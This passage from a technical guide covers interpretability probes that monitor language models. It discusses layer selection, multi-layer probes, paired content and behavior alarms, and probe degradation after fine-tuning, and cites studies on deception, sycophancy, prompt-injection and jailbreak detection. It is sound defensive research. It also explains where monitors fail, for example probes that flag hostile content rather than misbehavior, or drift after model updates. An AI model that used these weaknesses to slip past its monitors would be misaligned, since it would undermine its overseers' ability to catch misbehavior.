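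Among runs with the same behavior, the behavior probe's scores should also not separate hostile prompts from harmless ones. If they do, a single alarm threshold will trigger too many alarms on attacks that the model resists, even though the behavior curve looks good.

### Choosing on training data and testing on shifted data

Picking the layer with the highest measured AUROC makes that layer look better than it is. If 32 layers all had a true AUROC of 0.80 and independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of them would score about 0.84 by luck. Errors are similar in neighboring layers, so the real inflation is smaller, but the team still needs test data that wasn't used to choose the layer.

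McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer by five-fold cross-validation on conversations invented by GPT-4o. They trained on four-fifths of the data, scored the remaining fifth, and rotated until they had scored every part. They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical records and conversations about mental health, where the average AUROC was above 0.91. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43 percent of the high-stakes ones. Adding as few as 32 examples from the new setting noticeably improved performance, so a weak result in a new setting is often a reason to collect more examples before changing the layer.

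Kramár and colleagues trained on one collection of prompts, set thresholds on a separate one, and tested on a third that included long documents and jailbreaks absent from the first two. In setting the threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. AUROC doesn't include such weights, so a team has to set them itself.

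Taking the earliest layer with the top score can go wrong when the training task is too easy. Von Klinski and colleagues used that rule for most of their probes, but for two it would have selected layers 4 and 5 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. One of these was Apollo's probe, whose training examples differ only in an instruction to be honest or dishonest. Early layers can probably represent that difference without representing a lie. For these two probes, the researchers instead chose the layers using a separate role-playing dataset, which gave layers 22 and 36. When many layers are nearly tied on the training data, choosing the layer with a more difficult validation set is better than taking the first to reach the maximum.

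### Published choices

| Probe | Layer and depth fraction | Target | Read position | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B | 31 of 80 (0.39) | High stakes (content) | All tokens | Cross-validated accuracy on training data |
| Bajwa and Poesio, Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 32 (0.63) | High stakes (content) | All words, without formatting tokens | Earliest layer with the top cross-validated AUROC |
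| Bajwa and Poesio, same model | 19 of 32 (0.59) | Sycophancy in a supplied reply | The reply | Same |
| Bajwa and Poesio, same model | 12 of 32 (0.38) | Instruction to deceive | Part of a factual statement | Same |
| Apollo Research, Llama-3.3-70B | 22 of 80 (0.28) | Instruction to deceive | Part of a factual statement in training, the reply in use | Best on a role-playing dataset |
| Kale and Vishwanath, six models | Near the middle | Injection present (content) | Before the agent's next action | Nearest the middle among layers within 0.005 of the best |
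| Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | One middle layer, number not given | Request for a cyberattack (content) | All prompt tokens | Not stated |
| Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | All layers | Harmful exchange (content and reply) | Each token as it arrives | None needed |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, nine models | Six layers from 0.30 to 0.90 | Statement the model takes to be false | Last user message and reply | Evenly spaced |

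Most of the single-layer probes read a layer near the middle of the model, but most of them detect content or an instruction, so they offer little guidance on which layer to use for an alarm that must predict behavior.

The two high-stakes probes had the same target and source of training data, but the chosen layer was at a depth fraction of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.39 in the larger one. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that larger models may recognize high stakes earlier. The studies also used different selection scores and tokens. McKenzie and colleagues' curve declined only slowly after its peak, so part of the gap may have little practical importance.

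The exact layer may also matter less than the training prompts. For Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes, the choice of system prompts had far more effect than the choice of layer. If the behavior curve is flat across the middle of the model, improving the training prompts will probably help more than a finer sweep of layers.

### Probes that read several layers

Instead of choosing one layer, a team can train a separate probe at each of several layers and average their scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with six layers, leaving out any probe whose training loss was 0.6 or higher, which is not much better than guessing.

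Concatenation joins the activations from several layers into one long vector and trains a single probe on it:

score = w(1)·h(1) + w(2)·h(2) + … + w(L)·h(L) + b.

A concatenated probe is still a sum of one linear reading per layer, but training sets all the weights together, so one layer's reading can correct another's. Suppose an early layer's reading is 1 for a hostile prompt and 0 otherwise, and a late layer's reading is the same number plus 1 if the model is about to misbehave. The late reading is 1 both for an attack that the model resists and for a harmless prompt that leads to misbehavior. Subtracting the early reading from the late one leaves only the behavior. A concatenated probe can learn this subtraction from crossed data, but an average of separate probes can't, because the early layer on its own contains no information about behavior.

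The same probe learns something else if every hostile prompt in training leads to misbehavior and no harmless one does. The two groups then have readings of (1, 2) and (0, 0), and the difference of means gives weights of 1 and 2. With a threshold of 2.5, halfway between the groups, the four cases come out as follows:

| Case | Early reading | Late reading | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, misbehaves | 1 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
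| Hostile, behaves well | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Harmless, misbehaves | 0 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Harmless, behaves well | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The probe can read a layer that would let it isolate behavior, but it detects hostility instead because its labels did not reward the necessary subtraction. The real probes that overreacted to biological terms in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* had a related weakness, even though they read every layer. The paper's remedy was to require evidence from several parts of the text, which increased the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate by about 36 percent in relative terms.

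An attention design learns how much weight to give each token and layer. In the smaller of two versions that Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) tested in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, the probe first combines the tokens within each layer into one vector x(i), then combines the layers:

s(i) = tanh(w·x(i)), α(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j)), v = Σ α(i)x(i).

A linear classifier takes the result, v, as input. Because tanh keeps every s between −1 and 1, no layer in a 32-layer model can receive more than about 19 percent of the weight. This version can therefore weight some layers more heavily than others but can't select just one. The larger version uses the same kind of attention as the language model.

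The table gives F1 scores for probes on Llama-3.2-3B. F1 combines the share of unsafe prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The last column gives scores for probes trained on WildGuardMix, another set of safety prompts, and tested on ToxicChat.

| Way of combining tokens and layers | Added parameters | ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat, unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
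| Fixed pooling | 3,000 | 73.5 | 82.8 | 53.3 |
| Small attention design | 100,000 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| Large attention design | 35 million | 84.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 |

All three designs read every layer, so the gains come from learned weights and extra capacity, not from adding layers. The labels describe the prompts, so these results are evidence about the content the model reads. The July 2026 version of the paper reports similar findings on two larger models.

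Cunningham and colleagues varied the number of layers their probe read. A probe that read all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers missed about 1.4 percent of the attacks in a test set of jailbreaks, and every version that read fewer layers did worse. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on agents with hidden tasks, more complex multi-layer probes mostly did little better than a simple average of linear probes. On the larger models, the designs were within 0.05 of each other in AUROC, except on Kimi K3, where the two best reached 0.98 and the average reached 0.89. Kramár and colleagues did not compare their single-layer probe with one that reads every layer, so Google's choice of a single layer is not evidence against combining layers.

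A linear probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, assuming 46 layers. McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers for the same model, each wider than that estimate assumes, which would give about 667,000. Both figures are less than a ten-thousandth of the 8 billion operations that a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need. Storing every layer's activations to train the probe is a larger burden, especially for long documents.

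A combined probe is a sensible choice when the best layer varies between validation sets. The team still needs a crossed test set, and the steering test is harder because they have to change several layers at once to test the probe's direction.

### Two alarms and four outcomes

With separate alarms for content and behavior, a team can respond differently to each combination.

| Content alarm | Behavior alarm | Likely situation | Response |
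|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | The model is following a hostile input | Stop the action, quarantine the input and review the run |
| On | Off | The model is resisting a hostile input | Let the reply through, log the source and watch for repeated attempts |
| Off | On | The model is misbehaving without visible provocation, or the content alarm missed an attack | Stop the action and look for both causes |
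| Off | Off | Ordinary use | Continue, and check a small random sample |

The third row is the most informative about the model itself, but it includes errors from both alarms. Suppose the content alarm catches 95 percent of hostile prompts and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones, while the behavior alarm catches 80 percent of misbehavior and wrongly flags 10 percent of good behavior. If their errors are independent, about 99 of the 1,000 invented prompts will set off only the behavior alarm. About 38 of these are harmless prompts that led to misbehavior, 18 are attacks that the content alarm missed, and 43 are false alarms on good behavior. In real use misbehavior is much rarer, so false alarms would make up a far larger share of the row.

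A check that uses more compute can therefore follow the probe. In Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final score weighted the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The system flagged 0.05 percent of queries in a month-long background trial on real traffic. People trying to break it made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. Kramár and colleagues found that consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 8 percent of prompts where their probe was least certain gave fewer weighted errors than either method alone, though with wide error margins. Both systems mainly monitor for harmful use, so their results don't show how well a second check would confirm an alarm about the model's own misbehavior.

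### After fine-tuning or a change of model

Further training can make an old probe unreliable without removing the information it used to read. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance, which suggests that the model still represented the distinction, but along a different direction. Fine-tuning for privacy did the most damage to probes for private information, while safety training left probes for refusal and compliance comparatively stable.

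Even a small update to a model can make a probe less accurate. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 256 examples of refusals lowered the performance of standard probes by 8.1 points. Quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused no comparable drop. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes still worked on models trained to imitate another model's outputs, even though the relevant direction had rotated.

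After an update, the team should run the new model on the crossed test set and label its behavior again. The content labels remain valid, but the new model may resist attacks that the old one followed, which moves those prompts to a different cell. If the old probe's score has fallen, the easiest fix is to retrain it at the same layer. If that doesn't restore the score, the best layer may have changed, and the team needs to run a new sweep. In either case, the team should check the alarm threshold, because a shift in all the probe's outputs can change the number of false alarms without changing the AUROC.

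A model with a different architecture needs a full sweep because its layers don't correspond one to one with the old model's. Some methods reduce the labeling this requires. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moves probes between models using only unlabeled, neutral text, and finds that simple probes built from differences of means transfer best. Fabrizio and Guy, in *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out with Deep Learning*, describe a detector of false answers that treats the grid of layers and tokens like an image. For a new model, they retrained only a linear step that converts its activations to a common format, and the detector still beat ordinary probes. These methods can carry over a probe for content, but the team has to run the new model to learn whether it acts on that content.
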